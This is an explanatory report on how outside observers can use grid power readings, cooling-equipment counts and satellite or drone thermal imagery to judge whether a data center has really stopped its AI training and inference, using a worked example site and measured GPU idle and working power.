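# Satellite and power-grid signals of whether a data center has stopped running AI workloads

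## What changes outside a data center when its AI work stops

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Those that run artificial intelligence (AI) hold thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) or custom designs that do similar work, and the big ones use electricity on the scale of a city. A 1-gigawatt (GW) site draws as much power as about a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment.

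If an operator says its AI work has stopped, an observer who cannot enter the data center can still check the electricity going in and the heat coming out. Proposals for international limits on AI rely partly on checks of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a fallback in which operators power off their hardware and inspectors continuously verify that it stays off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think an outsider could probably confirm that a whole site has lost power from its power draw, knowledge of its on-site generation and perhaps thermal imaging. It is harder to confirm that AI work has stopped when the operator leaves every machine switched on, because much less changes outside the building.

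### From the power line to the chip

The Example site, used here as a running example, is one building whose servers and network equipment draw 100 MW at full load. This is its IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20 MW, so the site's load, the total power it draws at a given moment, is 120 MW. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of load to IT power, is 1.2. The site holds about 100,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which draws about 1 kilowatt (kW), including its share of the server's power.

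Electricity from the grid reaches a large site at a substation, a yard of transformers and switches near the buildings. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe the usual route from there in *Large Loads*, a report for grid engineers. A transformer lowers the voltage to between 11 and 15 kilovolts for distribution through the building, and another lowers it to around 400 volts for the server racks. Many sites put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) in between, a set of batteries and converters that powers the servers for a few minutes during an outage while backup generators start. Power supplies in the rack then convert alternating current to direct current at about 54 volts. Converters beside the chips finally lower it to roughly 1 volt, according to *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026).

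Grid power reaches the chips through several voltage reductions because current equals power divided by voltage, so delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a rack drawing 1 MW at 48 volts needs about 20,000 amperes, which is hard to carry even across a cabinet and harder still over long distances. Each conversion wastes a little power as heat.

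Some sites also make their own electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Stargate Abilene, a Texas site built for OpenAI that was planned to start on on-site gas power and connect to the grid later. Grid meter readings alone would have shown little of the site's early load.

### Load in, heat out

A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. The data that a site sends out carry very little energy, and friction turns the energy of the air and water moved by fans and pumps into heat. At full load, the Example site therefore takes in 120 MW of electricity and gives off 120 MW of heat, 100 MW from the computing equipment and 20 MW from everything else.

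Liquid carries the heat out of a modern AI building. Coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips, then warms a separate loop of water that flows to cooling equipment outdoors. The Example site uses air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines with fans that pull outside air over hot coils. Other sites use cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and the vapor carries away much of the heat.

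Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this link between power and heat to estimate the capacity of data centers from satellite images. Its analysts count the cooling units, measure the fans and calculate IT power from them. The model's results were 77% to 118% of the other estimates available for comparison, though the analysts had partly tuned the model on those same figures. The method measures how much heat a site could remove, and chillers look much the same in an ordinary photograph whether or not they are running. Epoch AI estimates that even sites in normal operation use only 60–80% of their capacity on average. Detecting a halt therefore requires signs of current use, such as surface temperatures, turning fans, vapor plumes or meter readings.

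A data center's electrical load and heat output are nearly equal, so measuring both adds less than an observer might expect. Comparing them can reveal power that one instrument missed. For example, a site with a low grid load and hot chillers is getting electricity from another source. Neither measurement reveals much about what the machines were computing, because a watt used for a chatbot heats the air as much as a watt used for a weather forecast.

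The electricity a data center draws and the heat it releases also match less closely over short periods. Batteries store energy and release it later, and some cooling systems store chilled water, which can shift cooling work by hours. An on-site power plant adds its own waste heat to the heat from the electricity it supplies.

### What "stopped" can mean

The two broad kinds of AI computing are training, which creates or changes a model, and inference, which runs a trained model to answer requests or do tasks. Here, a halt means that both have stopped at a site, whether or not the machines are still on. Idle machines, which are on but doing no useful computing, draw less power than working machines but still far more than machines that are switched off, which draw almost none.

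Throttling differs from all of these because the AI still runs, but at a reduced rate. Operators have ordinary reasons to throttle, such as using less power when the grid is short of it. Meier and colleagues describe a demonstration in Phoenix, Arizona, meant to show that AI sites could do this, in which software cut a GPU cluster's power by pausing some jobs and lowering the chips' clock speed and voltage.

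*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) writes the power of a facility as a fixed overhead plus the power of its AI workload:

P_fac(t) = P₀ + P_AI(t)

Even in this simple model the load does not fall to zero when AI stops. For judging a claimed halt it helps to split the total further, and to allow for power made on the site:

grid reading = P_AI + P_other + P_idle + P_overhead − P_on-site

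Here P_other is the power used by non-AI computing, P_idle is the power drawn by idle machines, P_overhead is the power used by cooling and lost in the system, and P_on-site is the supply that does not pass through the grid meter. A halt means P_AI is zero. The observer has only one measurement from which to estimate P_AI, and the other four terms are also unknown.

Suppose the grid reading at the Example site drops from 120 MW to 30 MW. If idle machines there draw about a quarter of their full power, every chip may be on but idle. The operator could equally have switched off three quarters of the servers and kept 25,000 H100-equivalents running AI at full speed, which would also draw 30 MW.

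The possible explanations for a reading taken after a claimed halt are these:

| Power reading | What may lie behind it | Has the AI work stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| High | AI is running | No |
| High | Other computing is running | Yes |
| High | Idle machines are drawing power | Yes |
| Low | The work has stopped | Yes |
| Low | The operator has throttled the work | No |
| Low | The site is drawing on a supply the observer does not see | Unknown |

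Real sites can mix several of these at once, so a high or low reading is not enough to establish whether AI work has stopped.

A site that also hosts cloud storage, business software or scientific simulation may be running those workloads rather than AI. Scher and Thiergart think satellite imagery is unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They also warn that comparing expected with actual power use becomes difficult when a site mixes AI chips with other kinds.

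A data center's demand on the grid can drop because it has switched to its own backup power. This happened on a large scale in northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a power line failed and nearby data centers reacted to the disturbance. PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, counted about 3,800 MW leaving its system without warning. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows total demand across PJM falling from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in 65 seconds. The load had moved to batteries and generators, but on a chart of grid load the drop looks like more than thirty Example sites shutting down together. Preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy, indicate that the load was back on the grid within 30 minutes.

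An earlier event of the same kind, in July 2024, involved about 1,500 MW. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, talked to the data centers' owners and found that they had moved their load to backup systems, according to its *Incident Review*. That time the load stayed off the grid for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off the grid at once*. So a gap in grid load of an hour or two is poor evidence of a halt, even when nobody is trying to mislead. The inference is a little safer at a site that only trains models. Meier and colleagues note that such sites often have no UPS for their servers, because they save their progress at intervals and can restart from the last saved point. A grid fault there may stop the work for a while.

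An operator can also move its work to another data center, a case not included in the table. Song and colleagues discuss such moves as a way to relieve a crowded grid. The AI work does stop at the first site, but it continues at the other.

### Two kinds of error

An observer can wrongly conclude that a data center has stopped its AI work or that it is still running it. A party that relies on the halt, such as a government that has stopped its own AI work in exchange, mostly fears that the observer will miss continued work, because the other side would then keep advancing while it did not. An operator that has really stopped fears being accused of cheating after giving up the income or research. The observer has reason to worry about both errors, since a reputation for false alarms would make a later, correct accusation less credible.

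When an observer relies on a single measurement, reducing the chance of rejecting a real halt raises the chance of accepting a false one. Suppose the observer of the Example site accepts a halt only when the load is below 20 MW. An honest operator whose idle machines draw 30 MW then fails the test. If the observer raises the limit to 40 MW, that operator passes, but so does the one still running AI workloads on 25,000 H100-equivalents. Better evidence can reduce both errors. The operator can also reduce both by switching the machines off, which removes the idle power that makes a halted site look like a working one.

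Operators may also have reasons to disguise what a site is doing. One that wants the benefits of AI while its rivals hold back has a motive to make an active site look halted. Scher and Thiergart expect any attempt to get around an agreement to be covert, and they consider well-resourced governments the main threat. A company may want to hide a failure or a lack of customers from its investors, and a government may not want an adversary to learn that its computing capacity is down, so either might prefer a halted site to look busy. Faked activity can mislead an observer even if it happens before anyone claims a halt, because the observer compares later readings with a baseline, the record of the site's earlier signals. If part of the power in that record went to machines doing nothing useful, the observer will misjudge how far the load should fall when the real work stops.

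### Milliseconds, hours and weeks

A GPU's power draw can jump within microseconds. Meier and colleagues explain that the server's power supply spreads the change over up to about 50 milliseconds, and that an inference site's power draw can fall 80–90% in under a second when requests pause. In training, one machine's failure stops the whole job, and 30–50% of the active load can disappear at once until the job restarts. This may happen tens of times a day. Sudden drops are therefore routine, but after a halt the load stays down.

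A planned shutdown may look more gradual. Some grid operators limit how fast a large load may change, and Song and colleagues cite limits of 10 MW per minute in Alberta, Canada, and 60 MW per minute in Denmark. The Example site would need 12 minutes to shut down from full load under the Alberta limit and 2 minutes under the Danish one. Equipment inside the site also alters rapid power fluctuations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes that power passes from chips to meter unchanged, whereas Song and colleagues stress that converters, batteries and cooling equipment shape the load on the grid. This disagreement matters a good deal for recognizing a workload from its rapid power fluctuations, but hardly matters for a halt that lasts days.

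A data center keeps giving off heat for hours after its machines stop, because its concrete, steel and water are still warm. The amount of stored heat is modest: if 1,000 cubic meters of water cools by 10 °C, it releases about 12 megawatt-hours, as much heat as the Example site gives off in six minutes at full load. Stored heat can obscure a halt for the first few hours, but it cannot explain chillers that are still rejecting tens of megawatts of heat a full day later.

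Satellites are the slowest instrument, providing usable images of a given site every few hours to every few weeks, depending on the satellite and the weather. A single thermal image showing a cool site might mean that AI work has been halted, or that a training job crashed ten minutes before the satellite passed. Work that starts and stops between two passes appears in neither image.

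## Estimating power use before and after a halt

To judge a claimed halt, an observer needs a rough estimate of how much power the site drew while running AI workloads and how much it should draw after they stop. A utility's load record gives the power use before the halt directly. Without one, the observer can start by estimating the site's maximum power use from an aerial photograph. The estimate for after the halt has to come from measurements of AI machines that are busy, idle or switched off.

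### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI starts its power estimates with the cooling equipment, which is usually visible around the building or on its roof. Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that there is often little direct information about a site's power, and cooling is a useful clue.

The analyst begins by identifying the type of cooling. From above, most units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, and images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less are sharp enough to count the fans. At Stargate Abilene, for example, the analysts saw rows of long units with 24 fans each and recognized air-cooled chillers. They then count the units, the fans on each unit and, where it matters, the fans' diameter and the floor area of the unit. To turn these into a cooling capacity per unit, they use statistical relationships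 fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with one model for chillers and another for cooling towers. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must also remove, so cooling capacity is somewhat larger than IT power. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Companies usually publish a yearly average PUE, which tends to be lower than the peak because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average across its data centers was 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

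One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the method at its best. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document for the site states the towers' capacity in a different unit, 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

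144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, so the permit confirms the step from fans to cooling capacity. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the building's IT power would be about 191 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.2 its total power would be about 230 MW. The permit doesn't confirm the overhead or the PUE, and an error in either would directly affect the final figure.

The method is usually less accurate than this. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Example site, which has 100 MW of IT power, 80% of estimates would then fall between about 71 and 140 MW. Larger errors are possible because, according to product specifications, the same cooling unit can remove from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on fan speed and other operating choices.

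The worst errors come from mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another. When the analysts applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Cooling towers use evaporation, which removes more heat than dry air alone, so treating a dry unit as a tower inflates the estimate. The analysts caught this error because the result was absurd, but they might have missed one that inflated it by half. Counting equipment also doesn't work for some buildings, such as those of Amazon's standard design, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

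An observer can reduce the error by estimating the same quantity in other ways. If the number of chips is known, Epoch AI multiplies it by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to cover the other computing equipment. It trusts this estimate more than the one from the cooling model. The backup diesel generators listed in air-quality permits provide another estimate, though at the largest AI sites they increasingly cover only part of the load. For one building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six power estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW and settled on 147 MW.

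### Why capacity is not current use

Sites normally use only part of their capacity, for several reasons that add up.

The equipment rarely draws the maximum power on its label. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) tested a server with eight H100 GPUs and a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. The server drew a median of 8.43 kW during a stress test that loaded the GPUs and the main processors together. That is 1.05 kW per GPU, close to the 1 kW assumed for the Example site.

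Operators may also deliberately limit their chips' power to below the maximum. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), Meta engineers describe this choice at a 150 MW data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, each of which can draw up to 1,200 W. Lowering the limit reduces each chip's speed proportionally less than its power use, so a fixed power supply can run more chips and do more work in total. The engineers calculated that the best limit was about 80% of the maximum.

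Finally, the chips are not always busy. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. The GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used if they had run at their rated power the whole time. University GPUs are probably idle more often than commercial ones because they are used for short experiments and debugging, but commercial GPUs are sometimes idle too.

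A data center may normally draw much less power than its estimated capacity, so an observer should not treat the difference between the two as halted work. For example, a site with an estimated capacity of 230 MW may draw 130 MW in an ordinary week.

### What machines draw when busy and when waiting

To predict the drop, the observer needs to know how much power the same equipment draws in different states. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of such measurements, taken ten times a second, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. Each server has four H100 GPUs and two ordinary processors, with a combined rating of 3,520 W. An idle GPU drew 72.5 W and an idle processor 64.1 W, so these six chips together drew about 420 W when idle, or 12% of their combined rating.

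The same group then used the servers to fine-tune a large language model (train an existing model further on new data), train an image generator and serve a 70-billion-parameter language model to streams of coding and conversation requests. During serving, a server's power rose quickly with the number of requests and then leveled off. It was already near 2.8 kW at a steady 25 prompts per second, and in other runs it peaked at about 2.9 kW even when prompts arrived far faster, because the extra prompts waited longer. Power was less steady during training. On 16 servers, the image generator's power swung between about 12 and 48 kW, or 0.75 to 3 kW per server, as the job alternated between light and heavy phases, so an observer has to average over hours to get a typical figure for training.

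The 12% idle share is too low for predicting a meter reading because it counts only the GPUs and processors. A server's memory, storage, network cards, fans and power supplies also draw power when the chips are idle. Latif and colleagues included these components by measuring at the rack's power unit, which supplies the whole server. Their server drew 1.86 kW when idle, 22% of its draw in the stress test, and a median of 7.92 kW, or 94%, while training a language model. They measured only one air-cooled server, and a liquid-cooled one might use less power for fans.

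An observer who applied the 12% figure to the Example site would expect its idle machines to draw 12 MW, but they may draw 22 MW. Even if the site had really halted, the extra 10 MW would look like 10,000 H100-equivalents still running AI at full power.

Idle power also depends on whether a program is still loaded. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) studied 14 H100s in commercial use for 18 days and then ran controlled tests on four types of GPU. When a program opens a session on an Nvidia GPU, the chip's clock jumps to a high speed and stays there even if the program does nothing. On an H100, this raised idle power from 71.8 to 121.7 W. The amount of memory the program filled had no measurable effect, and an H100 holding a real 7-billion-parameter model drew within 0.03 W of one holding a similar amount of empty data. Vadari also found that a software setting removes nearly all the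 extra power, so two operators with identical chips can have different idle loads.

Lei and colleagues saw the same two levels during ordinary jobs. An L40S, a smaller Nvidia GPU, drew about 110 W when its program was loaded but inactive and about 35 W after the program ended.

| Equipment | Idle | Idle with a program loaded | Working | Rated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 GPU (Vadari) | 54 W | 80 W | – | 300 W |
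| One H100 GPU (Vadari) | 72 W | 122 W | – | 700 W |
| One B200 GPU (Vadari) | 182 W | 234 W | – | 1,000 W |
| Four H100s and two processors (Vercellino and colleagues) | 420 W | – | 2.8–2.9 kW, serving at high demand | 3.52 kW |
| Complete server with eight H100s (Latif and colleagues) | 1.86 kW | – | 7.92 kW, training | 10.2 kW |

Between idle and full power lies the range in which most inference takes place. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, mapped it in detail with 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, sampling each GPU's power every 100 milliseconds. They varied one factor at a time, such as the size of the model, the length of the requests or the number of requests in progress. For serving with default settings, their results fit a simple curve for the power of each GPU:

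P = P₀ + S × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

P₀ is the idle power with the model loaded, and S is the range of power above it. The index z generally rises with the model's size, the number of requests in progress and their length. The function σ converts z into a fraction of S, from 0 to 1, and flattens as the GPU fills up. For most of the group's H100s, P₀ was 126 W and S was 537 W. Across the 253 runs used to fit the curve, the median error in average power was 2.7%.

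Because of this flattening, an observer may see little change in power even when the workload falls sharply. For an H100 serving an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 requests of moderate length in progress, the fitted values give z = 1.32, so the GPU uses 79% of its range and draws about 550 W. With half as many requests, z falls to 0.87, the share to 70% and the power to about 504 W, a drop of only 8%.

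The curve covers only GPUs, and its idle level varies between machines. One rented H100 host idled at 77.8 W per GPU with a model loaded, compared with 126.3 W on the others. Knowing which chip a site uses is therefore not enough to establish its idle power.

### From servers to a site

A site has thousands of servers in different states at once, so its total load is smoother than any one server's. Two groups have simulated this smoothing for inference.

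Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year of operation at a site with 284 of their four-GPU servers, rated at 1 MW in total. They used published data on how requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud service vary by hour and day. Mean power was 0.26 MW when requests occupied an average of 20% of the servers, 0.39 MW at 40%, 0.53 MW at 60% and 0.66 MW at 80%. These points lie almost on a straight line, which would put power at about 0.13 MW with no servers occupied. Power never exceeded 0.80 MW, even with every server occupied. In a similar simulation of a 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning, power peaked at about 7.3 MW.

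The straight line and the flattening curve are compatible because they apply to different ways of reducing work. Power use falls in proportion to the number of servers the operator frees, down to the idle level. If every server instead stays in use but handles fewer requests, power use hardly changes at first.

*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) models inference in more detail. The researchers measured the power draw of servers with eight A100s or eight H100s every quarter of a second, running seven language models at seven request rates. A GPU draws 80–90% of its rated power while it reads a prompt and 40–60% while it generates the answer, and a busy server does both at once for different users. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict which of about ten power levels a server would be at, based on the number of requests in progress and whether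 that number was rising. For most configurations of ordinary models, the predicted energy was within 5% of the measured energy. For two models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, the average error was about 11%.

One simulation covered a day at a site with 240 servers, each with eight A100 GPUs, and used requests based on Azure traffic. It added 1 kW per server for everything other than GPUs and multiplied the result by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3. Based on rated power, the site would draw 1.19 MW. The simulated load peaked at 0.75 MW and averaged 0.63 MW, 53% of the rated figure.

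The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the site's load after a halt. Wang and colleagues measured 72.9 W for an A100 with a model loaded but no requests. With eight of these GPUs and 1 kW for everything else, each server would draw 1.58 kW, and the site 0.49 MW. A complete halt with every machine left on would lower the average load by only 22%. The drop is small partly because the assumed 1 kW per server makes up about half of the average load in the simulation. Still, the estimate shows how little the load can fall at a site that was lightly used before the halt.

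Neither group compared its simulated site with meter readings from a real one. The simulations are useful for estimating the shape of the load and rough proportions, but less useful for predicting the exact load of a particular building.

### Cooling and other overhead

Multiplying by a constant PUE assumes that overhead falls in proportion to IT power, and Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that it does not. Some overhead hardly changes, because transformers lose power whenever they are connected, lights, controls and ventilation stay on, and pumps often have to keep a minimum flow. But cooling fans' power use can fall faster than the heat does if the operator's controls allow it, because slowing a fan a little saves a lot of power.

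Weather also changes the overhead. For each main switchboard at the Meta site, the planners allowed 2.7 MW for computing and 300 kW for mechanical systems, mostly cooling. Ardestani and colleagues show the daily peaks in mechanical power at one switchboard over ten months of 2025. The peaks rose in the northern summer and exceeded the planned level for short periods. A heat wave in the week after a halt could therefore hide part of the drop in power use, and a cold spell could exaggerate it.

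For the Example site, assume that 5 MW of the overhead is fixed and that the rest is 15% of the IT power:

site load = 5 MW + 1.15 × IT power

At full load this gives 120 MW. When idle machines draw 22 MW, it gives about 30 MW, so the PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.38. An observer who kept using 1.2 would estimate 25 MW of IT power from the 30 MW. That is 3 MW too high, about what 3,000 H100s draw at full power.

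### The Example site in each state

The example also needs an assumption about how busy the site was before the halt. In the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, the inference site drew an average of 53–66% of its rated power at 60–80% occupancy. Suppose the Example site's ordinary inference takes 65 MW of IT power. Idle servers with no program loaded draw 22% of their full power. Vadari measured an additional 50 W per GPU when a program is loaded, which adds 5 MW across 100,000 H100s.

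| State of the Example site | IT power | Site load | Change from ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 100 MW | 120 MW | +50% |
| Ordinary inference | 65 MW | 80 MW | – |
| Half the inference stopped, every server still in use | 60 MW | 74 MW | −7% |
| Half the inference stopped, freed servers idle | 43.5 MW | 55 MW | −31% |
| Half the inference stopped, freed servers off | 32.5 MW | 42 MW | −47% |
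| All chips idle, models still loaded | 27 MW | 36 MW | −55% |
| All chips idle, no program loaded | 22 MW | 30 MW | −62% |
| All servers and network equipment off | 0 MW | 5 MW | −94% |

Training does not need its own row because, at the 94% that Latif and colleagues measured, the site would draw about 113 MW, which is close to full load.

Stopping half the inference can leave the load anywhere from 42 to 74 MW, depending on what the operator does with the freed capacity. If the operator spreads the remaining requests over all the servers, the load falls by only 6 MW, to 74 MW, and the daily cycle would hide the change. In the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, the peak was 19% above the average, which would be a difference of 15 MW at the Example site.

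Confusing 42 MW with 36 MW would be worse, because half of the site's inference is still running at 42 MW and all of it has stopped at 36 MW. The 6 MW difference depends on the guess that ordinary inference used 65 MW of IT power. If it used 55 MW, switching off half the servers would bring the load to 37 MW, nearly the same as the load after a complete halt with the models still loaded.

Even a power draw of 30 MW, the lower of the two idle levels, does not prove a halt, because some servers could be running at full power with the rest switched off. Counting the fixed overhead lowers the estimate of that running capacity from 25,000 to about 22,000 H100-equivalents.

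Power use differs widely only between idle machines and machines that are off. With the machines off, a load of 5 MW is 25 MW below the lowest idle load, so the observer does not need an exact estimate of either. The observer still cannot rule out a small AI workload. If the fixed overhead were 2 MW and the observer believed it was 5 MW, the 3 MW difference could power about 2,600 H100-equivalents, including their cooling. The uncertainty would increase if the operator left some network or storage equipment on.

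### Comparing the site with its own past

Suppose an observer has no load record for the Example site and knows it only from photographs. With an error of up to a factor of 1.4, the estimate of its full load could fall anywhere from 86 to 168 MW, and the idle load predicted from it anywhere from 22 to 42 MW. The operator then claims a halt, and the measured load is 36 MW. An observer who had predicted 22 MW would find this far too high for idle machines and suspect the operator of cheating, while one who had predicted 42 MW might think some of the servers were off.

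An observer who knows that the site usually draws 80 MW can tell that 36 MW is a 55% drop. That percentage does not depend on a fan count or an assumed PUE, and a consistent error in the instrument does not change it. If the method always reads 20% too high, it gives 96 MW before and 43 MW after, which is still a 55% drop. Such errors are common even inside data centers. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstated the racks' power use, and the engineers corrected the figures with readings from panels higher up in the power distribution system.

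The observer still has to decide how large a fall to expect, which depends on how busy the site was. If the Example site had been at full load, leaving every machine idle with no program loaded would cut its load by 75%. The cut would be 62% if the site had been running ordinary inference, and 41% if it had been in a quiet period with 40 MW of IT power. A rule that the load must fall by, say, 60% would therefore accept some sites and reject others in the same state. Comparing the baseline with the capacity estimate shows roughly how much of the site was in use. An error of 1.4 in the capacity estimate matters less for this comparison than for predicting the idle load directly.

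The comparison also requires that nothing else has changed. The observer should compare a week after the halt with earlier weeks that had similar weather and a similar pattern of demand, and check recent images for new buildings or cooling units. If a growing site adds a building in the same month, a complete halt could look partial. The most valuable baseline period would be one when the machines were known to be on but idle, such as just after installation, because it would give the idle load directly and the observer would not have to rely on a figure from another laboratory's server.

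## Heat in satellite and drone images

An observer without meter readings can look for a data center's heat. Surfaces emit more thermal infrared radiation as they warm, so an infrared camera can show whether the data center's chillers are warmer than their surroundings. A warm chiller is good evidence that something inside the building is using power. Estimating how much power is harder, and a low-resolution image may not show the chiller at all.

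### From radiation to temperature

A thermal camera records radiation in a narrow band of wavelengths, and software converts the reading into a temperature. Landsat, a series of US government satellites whose images are free, uses wavelengths of about 10.5 to 12.5 micrometers. SatVu, a British company that sells much sharper thermal images, uses roughly 4 to 5 micrometers. Because air is fairly transparent in both ranges, radiation from the ground can reach orbit, but warm air itself emits little radiation at these wavelengths. The camera therefore hardly detects the hot air that carries away most of a data center's heat, and mainly detects solid surfaces warmed by the escaping heat, such as chiller coils and fan housings. The signal may be even weaker at a site with cooling towers, because much of the heat leaves as vapor.

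The conversion also depends on emissivity, the radiation a surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter at the same temperature would emit. Water, concrete and most paints have an emissivity above 0.9. Bare metal can be at 0.2 or lower, and it reflects the sky like a poor mirror. Leaving out the effect of the air in between, the camera receives:

radiation = ε × (emission of a perfect emitter at the surface's temperature) + (1 − ε) × (radiation from the sky)

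Here ε is the emissivity. Take a bare metal roof with an emissivity of 0.2 and a temperature of 27 °C, under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −23 °C. Across all wavelengths, the radiation leaving the roof equals that of a perfect emitter at −11 °C. If the roof warms by 10 °C, the reading rises by only 3 °C. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* reproduces test images from a light aircraft that show the same effect. In a night image of the docks at Birkenhead, England, small lakes appear bright and some buildings, probably with metal roofs, appear dark. Comparing the same roof before and after a claimed halt keeps an observer from mistaking low emissivity for low temperature, but the low emissivity still reduces the measured temperature change.

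Sunlight interferes with thermal images in two ways. Surfaces reflect some of it into the camera, mostly at shorter wavelengths, which is presumably why SatVu limits its sensor to 4.5–5 micrometers by day and uses 3.7–5 at night. Sunlight also heats the surfaces, and filters can't remove that effect. A dark roof at noon can be more than 20 °C hotter than the air, which may be a larger difference than a working chiller shows. Images from the hours before dawn are the most useful because most surfaces have lost the day's heat by then.

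Wind cools warm surfaces, so a windy night after a claimed halt could look like a halving of the load. A surface that gives off 100 watts per square meter might be 10 °C warmer than the air on a calm night but only 5 °C warmer in a wind that doubles the heat lost per degree of difference. Thick cloud blocks the radiation entirely. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises monitoring that works regardless of weather, which cannot be true of infrared images from orbit. Thin cloud and humid air are more likely to mislead, because they can lower the reading without leaving an obvious gap in the image.

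### How pixel size dilutes the heat

Each pixel of a thermal image gives one temperature for everything inside it. If a fraction f of the pixel is warmer than the rest by ΔT, the whole pixel reads warmer by about:

ΔT_pixel ≈ f × ΔT

Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 meters on a side, or 10,000 square meters. If 1,000 square meters of the Example site's chillers lie within one pixel and are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, they fill a tenth of the pixel and raise its reading by about 1 °C. A passing shower or a newly paved parking lot could change the reading by the same amount.

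SatVu's pixels are 3.5 meters on a side and cover about 12 square meters each. In the ideal case, the same chillers would fill about 80 of them, and those pixels would read the full 10 °C warmer. Large air-cooled chillers are often only about 2.5 meters wide, which is narrower than a pixel, so the contrast is lower if there are gaps between the units. Anthony Baker, SatVu's chief executive, said in The National (2026) that its cameras can see a vehicle, while those on Landsat and Europe's Copernicus satellites can see a building.

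*Land Surface Temperature*, a global map layer from the World Resources Institute, presents Landsat's heat measurements in 30-meter pixels, but the original measurements are coarser, and putting them on a finer grid adds no detail. NASA's MODIS measurements are coarser still, but they cover the whole Earth about once a day, and researchers have used them to study the surroundings of data centers.

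| Instrument | Thermal pixel | Time between passes | Effect of the 1,000 m² of chillers on a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 500 m after processing | About a day | 0.04 °C |
| Landsat | About 100 m | 16 days for each satellite | 1 °C |
| SatVu's HotSat | 3.5 m | 1–2 days for HotSat-1 | Up to 10 °C |
| Drone at a height of 100 m | Roughly 10–20 cm | Whenever someone flies it | 10 °C |

The two Landsat satellites in use together pass over a site every eight days. If cloud spoils half the passes, the observer gets a usable image about every 16 days. The satellites pass in mid-morning, when the sun is already warming the roofs, and collect night images only on request.

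### The HotSat satellites

SatVu has had few satellites in orbit, and not for long. HotSat-1 launched in June 2023 and stopped working that December because of a fault in its thermal imaging system. Its successor, HotSat-2, entered service in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). In December, SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported that HotSat-3 had just returned its first images.

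The European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1* lists a revisit time of one to two days for SatVu's first satellite. A single satellite can return to a site that often only by looking sideways, and at 45 degrees the pixels grow from 3.5 to 6.8 meters. SatVu plans ten satellites that could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer*. In clear weather, that many passes could let an observer follow a shutdown hour by hour, whereas an observer with two satellites could still miss a shutdown during a cloudy week.

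A baseline image from before a claimed halt is harder to get than a new image. Each HotSat scene covers only about 16 square kilometers, enough for a large campus, and the HotSat-1 archive at ESA holds 438 collections for the entire world. Unless someone ordered images of the site before the claimed halt, the observer will probably have no sharp baseline to compare with new images.

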